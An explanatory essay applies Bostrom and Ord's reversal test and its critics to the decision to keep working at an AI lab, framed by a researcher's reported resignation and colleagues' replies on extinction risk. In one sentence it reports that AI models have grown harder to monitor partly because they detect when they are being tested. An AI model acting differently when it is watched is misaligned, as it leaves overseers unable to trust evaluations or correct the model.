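# The reversal test and the decision to stay in a job at an AI lab

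## Why staying at an AI lab can go undecided

The reversal test is a way to check whether someone prefers the present state of affairs for good reasons or only because it is the present one. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised it in *The Reversal Test* (2006) for a debate about enhancing human intelligence, and thought the same form of argument would help in judging other reforms. It can also help someone decide whether to keep a job at an AI lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A simpler check with the same purpose is the join-today question: "If you did not already work here, would you take this job today?" Some people who could ask themselves this believe that the technology they work on may kill everyone, so their answer may affect more than their careers.

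### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in training a language model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far outstrips people at almost everything. Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026) that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

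Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, but not fake, and he was leaving the industry altogether. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what a company under pressure to race would do later. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest (become theirs to keep). Coxon left after only four, so he kept no Anthropic shares, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

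Two colleagues who remained at Anthropic answered him in public. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

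Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI systems, posted a longer thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something comparably bad, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. According to Marks, developers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no way to align them robustly. To the extent that they have a plan, he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align the present ones. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that he had signed an open letter in support of slowing down.

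The agreement went beyond these two. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, describes messages in an internal Anthropic chat where one employee said Coxon had only made public what colleagues had already been telling one another. This second-hand account of a few messages cannot show how common the view was. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, as The Next Web pointed out, and many serious researchers estimate a far lower risk, some effectively zero. But an employee who puts the risk at 1 percent faces the same kind of decision with different numbers.

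Three people at one company held broadly similar views of the danger, and one of them left. This isn't a controlled comparison, because their jobs differed. Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger and Marks do safety research, and a person could consistently think that the first kind of job adds to the danger and the second reduces it. They also seem to have judged the company differently. It is hard to believe both that a company is "trying its best" and that it is not "acting responsibly", unless one thinks that the best a company can do in a race falls short of responsible. The exchange doesn't show which of them chose well.

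### What insiders have said about staying

Hubinger's post gave no reason for staying, unless his remark about Anthropic's efforts counts as one. The Next Web suggested that nobody at the labs believes they can stop alone, because stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least. According to the outlet, Hubinger found that reasoning strong enough to keep working under, while Coxon did not. This may well be right, but it is the outlet's interpretation.

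Marks did give a reason. He wrote that he works on safety research at Anthropic because he hopes the work will lower the chance of extinction-level outcomes. Elsewhere in the thread he explained why AI developers as a group carry on, citing commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing less responsible developers. That belief bears on whether Anthropic should build advanced AI at all, while Marks's hope bears on whether he should work there. A company could be right to stay in the race even if it gains nothing from one more researcher, and a safety researcher could do some good at a company that is wrong to race. So an employee who explains why she stays by pointing to competitors has defended her employer's strategy but said little about whether she should work there.

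Marks's reason does not depend on his already being at Anthropic. Someone outside the company with the same skills and the same hope could offer it as a reason to apply.

Another possible reason is influence from inside. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described how researchers who stayed at OpenAI and other labs had clashed with company strategy and sometimes got their way. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and the company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

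It is harder to say how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that advances in the technology ultimately drive the company's policy positions, and sources close to the companies said that executives were also adapting to a political backlash. The people who claim this influence have an interest in the claim being true. OpenAI had also just fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign that the company will tolerate only so much dissent. Coxon also had some influence by leaving, since his announcement drew more than 115 million views by Axios' count. An employee who stays for influence would need to compare what she can do inside with what she could do by leaving, and ask whether she is one of the scarce researchers whose threat to leave would matter to the company.

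### Joining takes a decision, staying does not

Joining an AI lab takes a deliberate decision. An applicant goes through interviews, receives an offer with a deadline, and has to sign to accept it. The step is large enough that people with doubts about the industry sometimes justify it in writing. When Joe Carlsmith moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of the company's model Claude, he published an essay that takes half an hour to read aloud. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out his intentions towards the company and his views on safety-focused people working at such places. In the LessWrong copy, he also committed to arranging his life so that he could comfortably afford to leave. A reader there still asked why he felt comfortable taking shares at all.

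Nobody has to write such an essay to stay. An employee's contract continues by default, and she faces no deadline to renew her decision or leave. Suppose she put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent when she joined, and her estimate has gradually risen to 10 percent over four years. She might never have applied at 10 percent, but no single month brought enough news to make her reopen the question. She has therefore not decided whether the job is still worth doing at 10 percent.

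Unusually, Coxon had chosen to join Anthropic only four months before he resigned, so he had in effect recently answered the join-today question with a yes. According to Axios, he resigned because of the combination of pressure to win and models that are harder to monitor, partly because they can detect when someone is testing them. Such developments stand out to someone who can compare them with a recent decision to join. A colleague who had been at the company for four years could see the same developments but would have no recent decision to compare them with.

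In his announcement, Coxon asked other lab researchers whether they should "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. Nolan took this as a call to follow Coxon in resigning, though an employee can call for different conditions without resigning, as Hubinger and Marks arguably did that same week. Coxon's first option is the default, since an employee who does not choose keeps their head down.

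None of this counts against people who stay. Many have probably thought hard about it without saying so in public, and staying can turn out to be right even for someone who never explicitly decided to. But other people, and often the person staying, can't easily tell a considered decision to stay from no decision.

### Status quo bias and its suspected sources

Even when people consider whether to stay, they may favour the job they already have, so a calendar reminder to decide may not be enough. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". Its causes were not fully understood when they wrote, but there are several possible explanations.

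Loss aversion is the tendency to give something more weight when one sees it as a loss than when one sees it as a forgone gain. Most changes bring both gains and losses, so a person who overweights the losses will tend to keep things as they are. A lab employee would lose her salary, her colleagues and her early access to new models by leaving, and these may influence her more than they would an outsider weighing an offer, who sees them as gains she could turn down.

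The endowment effect makes people find a thing more desirable as soon as they own it. In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90 percent kept their gift when they could have swapped it for the other. A role, a team or a place on an important project might become more appealing in the same way.

Omission bias is a preference for a harm that results from not acting over a smaller harm that results from acting. It may explain some findings that researchers had earlier attributed to status quo bias. Applying it to a job is a little odd, because an employee who stays still goes to work and trains models. Staying is an omission only relative to the choice of whether to resign. If she thinks of resigning as an action and staying as merely continuing, she may hold herself less responsible than she should for what her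 work leads to.

Regret avoidance means choosing the option one expects to blame oneself for least. An employee may find it worse to imagine resigning and watching her replacement do the job badly than to imagine staying and watching things go wrong anyway, even if she thinks the second outcome is more likely.

### How sunk costs differ

Sunk-cost reasoning often occurs alongside status quo bias, but it is a separate mistake. It means continuing because of money, time or effort already spent, even though no present choice can recover it. Status quo bias doesn't require any such investment. The students had only filled in a short questionnaire to get their mugs, and a lab employee could be biased toward keeping her new job as early as her first week.

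The two can even push in opposite directions. Take an engineer who has spent a year of evenings preparing to leave her lab and start a company, and whose plan now looks poor. Sunk-cost reasoning would urge her to leave, so that the year was not for nothing, while status quo bias would urge her to stay. More often they push the same way, as with a researcher who has seven years behind her at the lab where she still works. In Coxon's case they come apart by degree: quitting Anthropic meant abandoning four months' work, but quitting the industry meant abandoning three years' experience in pretraining. (Unvested shares belong under neither heading, because they are a payment still to come.)

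Someone who imagines herself as an outsider deciding whether to join today sets aside both her present position and her past investment. If her answer changes, at least one of them may have been influencing her, but she can't tell which from this test.

### Preferring to stay is not in itself a bias

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an "inappropriate" preference for the status quo because some preferences for it are reasonable. An employee who leaves a job faces transition costs, the one-off burdens of making a change, such as a job search, perhaps a move to another city, and months of learning new work. She also knows her present job better than any alternative. Either may be a sound reason to prefer staying.

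Attachment is a harder case. The students may have grown fond of their mugs, and Bostrom and Ord allow that acting on a liking need not be irrational, even if there is no reason for the liking. If an employee asks only what would make her happy, her fondness for her team is a fair consideration. They do not allow the same for ethical judgements, where the task is to judge which outcome is better and people's feelings count only as part of the consequences. If the employee asks whether her staying makes a catastrophe more or less likely, her fondness for the team is no evidence either way. Even where her feelings do count, she may misjudge them. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last, so she might miss the team for less time than she expects.

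Each side can also suspect the other of bias. Bostrom and Ord noted that in the debate about enhancement, supporters could accuse opponents of a bias against the new, and opponents could accuse supporters of a bias towards it. The same stalemate could easily arise at a lab. A researcher who leaves may suspect that her colleagues are rationalising a comfortable position, and they may suspect that she was drawn by the drama of resigning. The two sides cannot settle who is right by trading suspicions unless they have a way to test a preference for the status quo without first assuming that the preference is mistaken.

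## How Bostrom and Ord's reversal test works

Bostrom and Ord tried to break this stalemate without deciding in advance who was biased. They ask someone who opposes a change whether she would welcome the opposite change. If she opposes that too, she has to explain why the present position is better than the positions on either side.

### Raising and lowering intelligence

Bostrom and Ord's example is a medically safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence, which they assume to be genetic engineering. Many people think the consequences would still be bad. Some fear that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Others fear that an enhanced minority would oppress everyone else. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether a safe way of lowering intelligence would be good on balance.

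Hardly anyone thinks society would be better off if human intelligence were slightly lower. A person who also opposes a slight increase therefore believes that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make society worse off. She may be right, but nobody set the level of human intelligence with society's welfare in mind, so it would be surprising if it were better than every nearby level.

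The general form of the reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a certain quantity (a "parameter", in the original wording) would have bad consequences overall. She then considers changing the same quantity in the opposite direction. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why things "cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". If she can't, there is reason to suspect her of status quo bias.

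A person can pass the test by favouring the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposed the genetic enhancement of children because, he argued, parents should remain "open to the unbidden". He seems to have thought that parents already influence their children's traits too much, so Bostrom and Ord allow that his view may pass. They are more critical of the US President's Council on Bioethics. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the Council raised many doubts about using medicine to lengthen healthy life, and briefly considered whether lives had already become too long. It then said it would not favour shortening them, denied that the present average was ideal, and dropped the subject. If the Council thought that longer and shorter maximum lifespans would both be worse than the present one, it needed to explain why.

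### Why few values are local optima

The reasoning behind the test concerns quantities that vary continuously, such as height and temperature. If a graph shows how good the consequences are at each value of the quantity, the curve may rise and fall, but it will usually have only a few peaks. Almost everywhere else it slopes, so a small enough change in one direction would make things better. Someone who says that even a slight change in either direction would make things worse is therefore claiming that the present value is at one of the few peaks.

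Bostrom and Ord give no figures, but a made-up case shows how the odds work. Suppose the quantity can range over 100 units, and the curve has three peaks, far apart and each falling away evenly on both sides. Someone proposes a change of one unit. A one-unit step towards the nearest peak is an improvement if the present value is more than half a unit from it. From any closer, the step overshoots and ends up lower than it began. The values from which a step in either direction makes things worse therefore fill one unit around each peak, or 3 units out of 100. If the present value is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the chance that a person is right to oppose both changes is 3 percent.

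With a change of ten units, the same calculation gives ten units around each peak, and the chance rises to 30 percent. Because it is not very surprising for a wide interval to contain a peak by chance, the test tends to be less conclusive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote.

These odds depend on treating the present value as random, and sometimes there is good reason not to. An employee who has adjusted her working hours for years, until both a longer and a shorter week felt worse, has a decent explanation of why her hours might be at a local optimum. Someone who simply accepted the hours in her contract lacks that explanation.

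### Four replies, and what each must show

Bostrom and Ord consider four replies that an opponent of enhancement could make. One is that evolution has already found the best value for the trait. This is plausible for the average ratio of heart size to body size, because natural selection would have worked against hearts that were too large or too small. But to use the reply for any given trait, the opponent must show that the trait plays the same role now as it did for our Pleistocene ancestors, and that its costs and benefits trade off in the same way. She must also show that evolution had time to find the best value, and that what helped those ancestors reproduce also makes people's lives go well.

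Bostrom and Ord argue that intelligence fails on all of these counts. Life on the savanna did not require literacy, numeracy or long concentration on abstract material. A larger brain needs more energy, which mattered when food was scarce, and a larger head made birth more dangerous before modern obstetrics. Evolution may also fail to produce a trait that is useful only when fully developed and harmful at the stages in between. And natural selection may well have favoured a capacity for cruelty, so what it favours is a poor guide to what is good for us.

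The reply from transition costs is that making a change may be too burdensome to be worthwhile, even if the present value is not a local optimum. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than the units used in the United States, yet switching might be so expensive that the country should keep what it has. Someone who makes this reply must show that the one-off burden of changing outweighs the lasting benefit. For intelligence, the burdens might include new school curricula and some friction in families where the children are much cleverer than their parents. Bostrom and Ord think it is easy to overstate such burdens, because schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons and the benefits of enhancement would be permanent. The point about permanence is weaker for a change of job, because someone who expects to stay in her next post for three years has only that long for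 the benefits to outweigh the burden of moving.

A person can also accept that the present value is probably not the best and still think it too risky to change. Suppose a change has a 90 percent chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 10 percent chance of bringing a loss of 200. It would probably turn out well, but on average it makes things worse by 11 (an expected gain of 9 minus an expected loss of 20). In Bostrom and Ord's view, uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains, so the argument from risk must show that they are. Pointing out that the consequences are uncertain is not enough, since they could also turn out better than anyone expects.

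Bostrom and Ord suspect that people often misjudge the balance of a change's harms and benefits because possible harms are easier to picture. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of modern humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could hardly have foreseen literature, music or humour, so it would have overlooked most of the benefits. Bostrom and Ord add that a change which creates new risks may also reduce old ones, as greater intelligence might help people to deal with pandemics. An honest assessment has to count both. Someone thinking of leaving a job likewise has to count the risks of staying as well as the risks of leaving, though only the risks of leaving are likely to feel new.

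The remaining reply comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. On this view, the very good lives that enhanced people would have are no reason to create them. Anyone who relies on this reply must show that enhancement would not benefit the people who do count. Bostrom and Ord doubt that anyone could show this, because people alive today might gain from a cleverer younger generation that found more cures and produced more wealth to support them in old age. The reply is weaker still when existing people would themselves be enhanced. Almost everyone agrees that it would be foolish to lower one's own intelligence by eating lead paint, and anyone who agrees needs a reason to think that a small increase would not be good for them. A very large increase could perhaps turn someone into a different person, which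 might be bad for the original person. But children change enormously as they grow up, and we do not think this is bad for them.

Someone defending the status quo needs only one of these four replies to succeed. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of them justifies keeping intelligence at its present level, but they do not claim that the status quo can never be justified.

### The double reversal test

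People have to judge by intuition whether lasting benefits outweigh transition costs, and that intuition may itself be biased towards the status quo. Bostrom and Ord therefore extended the test into the double reversal test, which they introduced with a story.

A poison gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, there is no other source of water, and it will cause mild brain damage in everyone. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to offset the damage. Almost everyone would agree that people should take it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear. The therapy is permanent, so as people recover they will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Should they put more poison in the water, or have neurosurgery, to keep their intelligence where it is?

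That would seem absurd. But if they do nothing, they will end up in the same state as a population that never had poison in its water and chose to enhance itself. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if it is good to reach that state by leaving the water alone, it is also good to reach it by choosing enhancement.

The general version applies to someone who thinks that either increasing or decreasing a quantity would be bad. She imagines that a natural factor threatens to move the quantity in one direction, and asks whether it would be good to intervene to offset the change. If so, she imagines that the factor is about to vanish, and asks whether it would be good to reverse the intervention. If not, there is "a strong prima facie case" for making the intervention even without the natural factor.

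The story works because it separates two meanings of "status quo". The term can mean the present value of a quantity, here the level of intelligence people are used to, or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. In most debates about enhancement the two coincide, since intelligence will stay roughly as it is if we do nothing, and a bias towards either would lead a person to oppose the change. When the poison first appears in the story, taking the therapy preserves the familiar level of intelligence. When the poison is about to vanish, preserving that level would take another intervention, and doing nothing lets intelligence rise. A person attached only to the present level should then want to add more poison. If she does not, it becomes harder to believe that she opposed enhancement because the present level was best.

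Bostrom and Ord consider a few ways the two routes might differ. People in the story would have had years to get used to the idea of the therapy, so they might find the rise in intelligence less disturbing, but it is hard to believe that this decides the matter. Direct enhancement might also set a precedent for further enhancement in a way that treating brain damage does not. In response to the worry about precedent, they imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and then a recovery, which leaves people far more intelligent than today. They ask at which point in the series it would have been better to leave the damage untreated or to prevent the recovery.

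The double reversal test does not always favour change. Suppose the proposal is to make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, vehicles and buildings suit people of the present height, and growing would bring no obvious benefit. If something threatened to make people shorter, they might take growth hormone to prevent it. After the threat passed, they might well have reason to stop taking the hormone or find another way to keep their height the same. Someone who wants to preserve the present height gives the same answer at every stage, and transition costs are a good enough reason for it.

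### Are the transition costs already included?

Bostrom and Ord say that the double reversal test already takes account of all four replies, including transition costs. If someone judges that, all things considered, it would be bad to reverse the therapy once the poison has gone, she has already weighed the difficulty of adjusting to a cleverer population. For example, schools would need new curricula whether pupils became cleverer because the poison cleared or because their parents chose enhancement.

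Christian Weidemann objected, in *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* (2009), that the double reversal test can distract from the practical question. For many proposed enhancements, that question may be whether the benefits are worth the transition costs. In the test's story about poison, people undergo therapy to avoid brain damage. By the time the poison clears, the therapy is over, and they no longer have to ask whether they would have undergone it for higher intelligence alone.

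A person with no bias at all could keep the enhancement in the story and yet decline it in real life. Let B be the lasting benefit of higher intelligence, A the burden of adjusting to it, C the burden of carrying out the therapy, and R the burden of reversing it. When the poison is about to vanish, people who leave the therapy in place gain B − A, while people who reverse it lose R, so they should leave it in place if B is greater than A − R. Without any poison, people who choose enhancement gain B − A − C, so they should choose it only if B is greater than A + C. An unbiased person would therefore make different choices in the two cases if B lies between A − R and A + C. For example, if B is 5, A is 3, C is 4 and R is 2, keeping the enhancement is better than reversing it by 4, but choosing it from scratch leaves people worse off by 2.

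So Bostrom and Ord are right about the cost of adjusting to the new state, which appears in both comparisons, but wrong about the cost of making the change, which appears in only one. The two thresholds differ by C + R. This difference is small in their own example because they stipulate that the therapy is safe and affordable and describe the means of reversing it as simple. Weidemann's objection therefore barely weakens their conclusion about intelligence. It matters more when making the change is itself costly, as changing employer often is. Someone who would not undo a move that circumstances had forced on her may still be right not to make it voluntarily.

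### Attempts that backfire

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), the philosopher Steve Clarke argued that the simpler test needs modifying and that the burden of proof it imposes needs a clearer description. He also argued that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet this burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognised.

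The original wording has a gap that matters for decisions, because it covers changes to a quantity but not attempts to change it. A person deciding what to do can only choose whether to attempt a change, and the attempt can backfire. It is more useful for her to compare an attempt to raise the quantity with an attempt to lower it.

Because of this difference, someone can oppose both without thinking the present value is the best. Suppose higher intelligence would be better by 10 and lower intelligence worse by 10. An attempt to raise it works 40 percent of the time and otherwise lowers it by the same amount, so on average the attempt makes things worse by 2. An attempt to lower it nearly always works, so on average it makes things worse by almost 10. Anyone who believed these figures should oppose both attempts, even if they think the present level is too low. Such beliefs are plausible,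 since it is generally easier to damage a complicated thing than to improve it. Bostrom and Sandberg make a similar point in *The Wisdom of Nature*, writing that when people manipulate complex evolved systems they poorly understand, their interventions "often fail or backfire".

In their original example, Bostrom and Ord set this problem aside by assuming that the method is medically safe. People making real decisions can't assume that a change is safe. An engineer at an AI lab may believe that she should spend more of her time on safety research but hesitate to ask for a transfer, because she might lose her manager's trust by asking and end up with less freedom than before.

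The original wording also demands a great deal from a defender of the status quo, who must explain why the position "cannot be improved" by changing the quantity. It seems fairer to ask her to show that a change would do more harm than good on average, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability, which is also how Bostrom and Ord treat risk. Showing only that harm is more likely than benefit would not be enough, because a change with a 60 percent chance of a small harm and a 40 percent chance of a large benefit may still be well worth making.

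Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, rejected the burden of proof altogether. He argued that people who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, whereas Bostrom and Ord demand a justification from people who decline to prepare for a technology that may never exist. He also accused them of a false dichotomy, in which a person must either believe that human nature is already at its best or endorse enhancement.

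The charge of false dichotomy seems overstated, because someone who cites transition costs or risk can oppose enhancement without believing that anything is at its best. Nordmann also accepts that the charge does not straightforwardly apply to the double reversal test. His complaint about speculative technology is stronger, but it has little bearing on a job, since an employee can resign this week. More relevant here is a footnote in which he objects to viewing a human being as a collection of parameters that one can optimise "in isolation of each other". The same objection applies to jobs. If an employee moves half her time from building models to testing them, her influence, her colleagues and her access to information may all change as well. She can't say whether the move would be an improvement until she has identified what else would change.

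### What it means to fail

The original test applies to beliefs that a change would have bad consequences for the world. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, restated it to cover preferences of any kind. If a person prefers the status quo to both an increase and a decrease in some quantity, she must explain why changing the quantity could not improve her position. If she can't, she has reason to suspect that she has an irrational bias. This version better suits the decision to stay in a job, because an employee can prefer to stay without any view about how staying affects the world.

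Nebel adds the word "irrational" because he uses "status quo bias" neutrally, for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, and he argues that this tendency is sometimes rational. To recognise it, he suggests asking whether a person would still prefer an outcome if she learned that it was not the status quo. If she would, her preference is probably based on something else about the outcome.

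He also lists reasons that often justify keeping things as they are, including transition costs, uncertainty about the alternatives, and the effort of deliberating. For example, he took the same cycling route every time, although it might not have been the shortest, because working out a new one for each trip would have been tiresome. That effort is a good reason to repeat a bicycle route but a much weaker one for keeping a job that might contribute to a catastrophe, since a few days of thought would be a small burden by comparison.

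Critics of status quo bias generally reject several other considerations as irrelevant. Nebel's list includes sunk costs, the ease of doing nothing, and the mere fact that something exists or has lasted a long time. In the critics' view, someone who can offer only reasons like these has failed the test.

Failing the test is evidence of an irrational bias, but Nebel stresses that the evidence is fallible. A person may have a good reason that she can't put into words, as an experienced doctor may sense that a patient is ill before being able to say why. An articulate person may also pass the test by inventing a reason that had nothing to do with her preference.

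Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of people with an irrational bias would fail to give a good reason, and so would 20 percent of people without the bias. If the odds that an employee is biased are even before she takes the test, failing it raises them to 7 to 2, or a probability of about 78 percent. Others should take that seriously, but if they concluded that every employee like her was biased, they would be wrong more than one time in five.

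Bostrom and Ord go further and infer that if someone's considered judgement changes after the test, bias must have affected her earlier judgement, because the test is designed to remove bias. But she might have changed her mind because she was tired of arguing, or because she wrongly assumed that a reason she could not state did not count.

The test is also one-sided, because it can raise suspicion only about people who favour the status quo. Someone who is too eager for change will say that one direction is good and the other bad, and so will pass. In *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, Hofmann (2019) argued that status quo bias may explain less of the opposition to new technology than ethicists have claimed, and that an unwarranted optimism he calls "progress bias" may be just as strong. He proposed a separate test for progress bias. A researcher drawn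 to the drama of resigning from an AI lab would need a similar test, since the reversal test would not reveal her bias.

### What the test can be used on

Bostrom and Ord designed the test for judging consequences. They leave open whether some acts are wrong regardless of their results, and the test cannot settle that question. An employee may believe that helping to build a dangerous technology is simply wrong, even if someone else would do the same work in her place. She does not fail the test by refusing to weigh outcomes. If part of her objection is about outcomes, she can still apply the test to that part.

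Bostrom and Ord say in a single sentence that the test can help with an individual's prudential decisions, meaning decisions about what is good for oneself. They don't work through a case, although the lead paint example comes close. Where there are more than two options, they suggest comparing them in pairs. They notice that the test seems to change fewer minds about economic policy than about human enhancement, and guess that people are less biased about economic changes because they have more experience thinking about them. If that guess is right, someone who has changed jobs several times may have less bias to correct than someone who joined a lab straight from university.

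The restriction to continuous quantities is the most awkward one for a decision about a job. Intelligence can go up or down by degrees, but a person either works at a lab or does not, and there is no obvious opposite of resigning. The join-today question avoids this problem because it does not require a quantity. It is an example of a related method that the EA Forum's entry on the reversal test describes separately. In that method, a person imagines that the alternative is the status quo and asks whether she would switch to what she actually has. An employee who wants to use the reversal test itself must first find something about her work that could increase or decrease.

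## Choosing which question to ask about the job

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test does not fit the choice between staying and leaving, because jobs do not lie along a single scale. An employee who decides that a university post would be worse than her present job has learned nothing about whether a charity post would be better.

It also wouldn't be much of a coincidence if she already had the better of two options. If the only options are staying and leaving, and she knows nothing else about them, staying has about a 50 percent chance of being better, compared with 3 percent in the made-up case with three peaks. She may be wrong to stay, but she isn't claiming anything improbable, so the burden of proof doesn't shift to her.

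She can still check for status quo bias in two ways. She can find a part of the job that varies by degrees and apply the original test to that, or she can imagine starting from a different position and see whether she would still choose the lab.

### More or less of the same work

For someone worried about catastrophe, the most relevant quantity is probably the share of her working time spent making models more capable. Coxon's share was presumably high, since he worked on pretraining. In a more mixed job, an engineer might spend 60 percent of her time on training runs and 40 percent on testing models for dangerous abilities. She could ask whether it would be better to spend 70 percent of her time on training runs, or 50 percent, and if neither, why 60 percent is the right share.

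If she thinks 50 percent would be better, she passes the test and has a reason to talk to her manager. If she would resist a change in either direction, she needs to explain why. Her manager probably chose 60 percent based on what the project needed and who was free, so it would be a coincidence if that share were also best for the world. But it could still be a local optimum. Perhaps the people who train a model listen to her warnings about it only because she is one of them, and at 50 percent she would lose her place on their team. At 70 percent she might not have time to finish her tests.

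Her answer also depends on what she would do instead of the training work, since an extra half-day of testing is worth more than an extra half-day of meetings. If a colleague takes over the training work she drops, the lab will train the same models, and her share will matter less than it seemed to.

The test is weaker for someone whose work is all pretraining, because her share of it can only go down. If more of this work is always better, or always worse, the best share is at one end of the range. It is therefore not especially surprising if an extreme share is best, and she has less to explain than the engineer at 60 percent.

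An employee can also apply the reversal test to her planned leaving date, which comes closer to the decision about whether to stay. If she plans to leave in two years, she can ask whether eighteen months or thirty would be better. Employees with no date in mind are the most likely to be staying by default, but they would have to choose a date before they could test it.

A convincing answer about how she should divide her week at the lab would not settle whether she should stay, because even the best division may be worse than not working there.

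### The join-today question

She can consider the job as a whole by asking, "If you did not already work here, would you take this job today?" The management writer Peter Drucker gave organisations much the same advice. In *Drucker on Planned Abandonment* (2018), a teaching text that draws on three of his books, he urges leaders to put every product, service and process "on trial for its life" on a regular schedule and to ask, "If we did not do this already, would we ..."

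If the answer was no, Drucker wanted the organisation to ask "What do we do now?" and then act, rather than do another study. But he did not always recommend closing an activity at once. Programmes in slow decline could continue as long as they produced results and received no extra resources. A lab employee might similarly keep her job for now but turn down a larger role.

Drucker's wording and timing varied. Dialogue Review's *How to avoid inevitable failure* reports that he recommended asking every three years. TIME's *The Drucker Difference* quotes an interview in which he praised a company where a group of junior people, "never the same people", met every three months to examine one part of the business. They asked whether they would "go into it the way we are now". An employee who wouldn't take her job the way it is now might still accept a different post at the same lab, so a no may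 be about the role rather than the employer. Unlike that company, she can't bring in new people to judge her job, but she could explain her answer to a friend who has no stake in it.

Jack Welch, who ran General Electric for twenty years, credited two of Drucker's questions with setting off the company's growth, and the first was a version of this one. *Drucker's Theory of Abandonment*, by O'Reilly, tells the story and notes that General Electric's market value rose more than twenty-five-fold under Welch. A chief executive's account of his own success is weak evidence that the question caused it. Dropping a product is also easier for a company than quitting is for an employee, because the company still has its other products, whereas the employee has to find another job.

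In a version of the test that involves money, Lifehacker Australia asked readers whether they would move to another city for a $13,000 raise. It then asked whether they would take a $13,000 pay cut to move back if they already lived there. Both decisions are between the same two outcomes, the present city at the present wage and the other city at $13,000 more. Someone who says no both times prefers whichever city she is in, unless the expense or trouble of moving explains both answers. In a similar exercise, a person imagines already living in the city she is thinking of moving to. EA Forum's *Reversal test* credits this exercise to a checklist of rationality habits that Anna Salamon posted on LessWrong in 2012.

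The wage version applies easily to a job at an AI lab. Suppose a researcher at a lab would earn $150,000 less at a university. She can ask whether she would take that pay cut to leave the lab, and then whether she would join the lab for a $150,000 raise if she already worked at the university.

### Asking an outsider whether she would quit

Someone who refuses to work at an AI lab can make the same swap by asking, "If I already worked there, would I quit?" Suppose a university researcher has turned down two offers from labs because she thinks their work endangers everyone. If she would quit, her refusal does not seem to depend on already being outside the labs. If she would stay because by then she could argue for caution from within, she needs to explain why the same reason does not lead her to apply. She may have a good explanation, for instance that a new recruit would have no influence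 for years.

An outsider also has a status quo, and she may be as attached to it as an employee is to hers. She can refuse an offer without giving up anything she already has. An employee who wants to examine her decision to stay could therefore ask a friend outside the lab, who shares her beliefs about the danger, whether she would join and whether she would quit if she already worked there. If the friend would refuse to join but admits she wouldn't quit, their shared beliefs haven't determined the answer for either of them.

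### Swapping the starting point

Philosophers have used this kind of swap to debate whether anything matters to us besides our experiences. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she wanted through electrodes attached to her brain. Most people say they would not plug in for life, and many philosophers took this to show that contact with reality matters in itself.

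In 1994, Adam Kolber reversed the experience machine question by asking readers whether they would "get off of an experience machine to which you are already connected", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Joshua Greene independently suggested the same question in a conference paper in 2001. According to the EA Forum, both men suspected that most people would refuse to disconnect as well as refuse to connect, and later experiments largely supported this. If people keep whichever life they already have, their refusal to connect is poor evidence that they value reality for its own sake.

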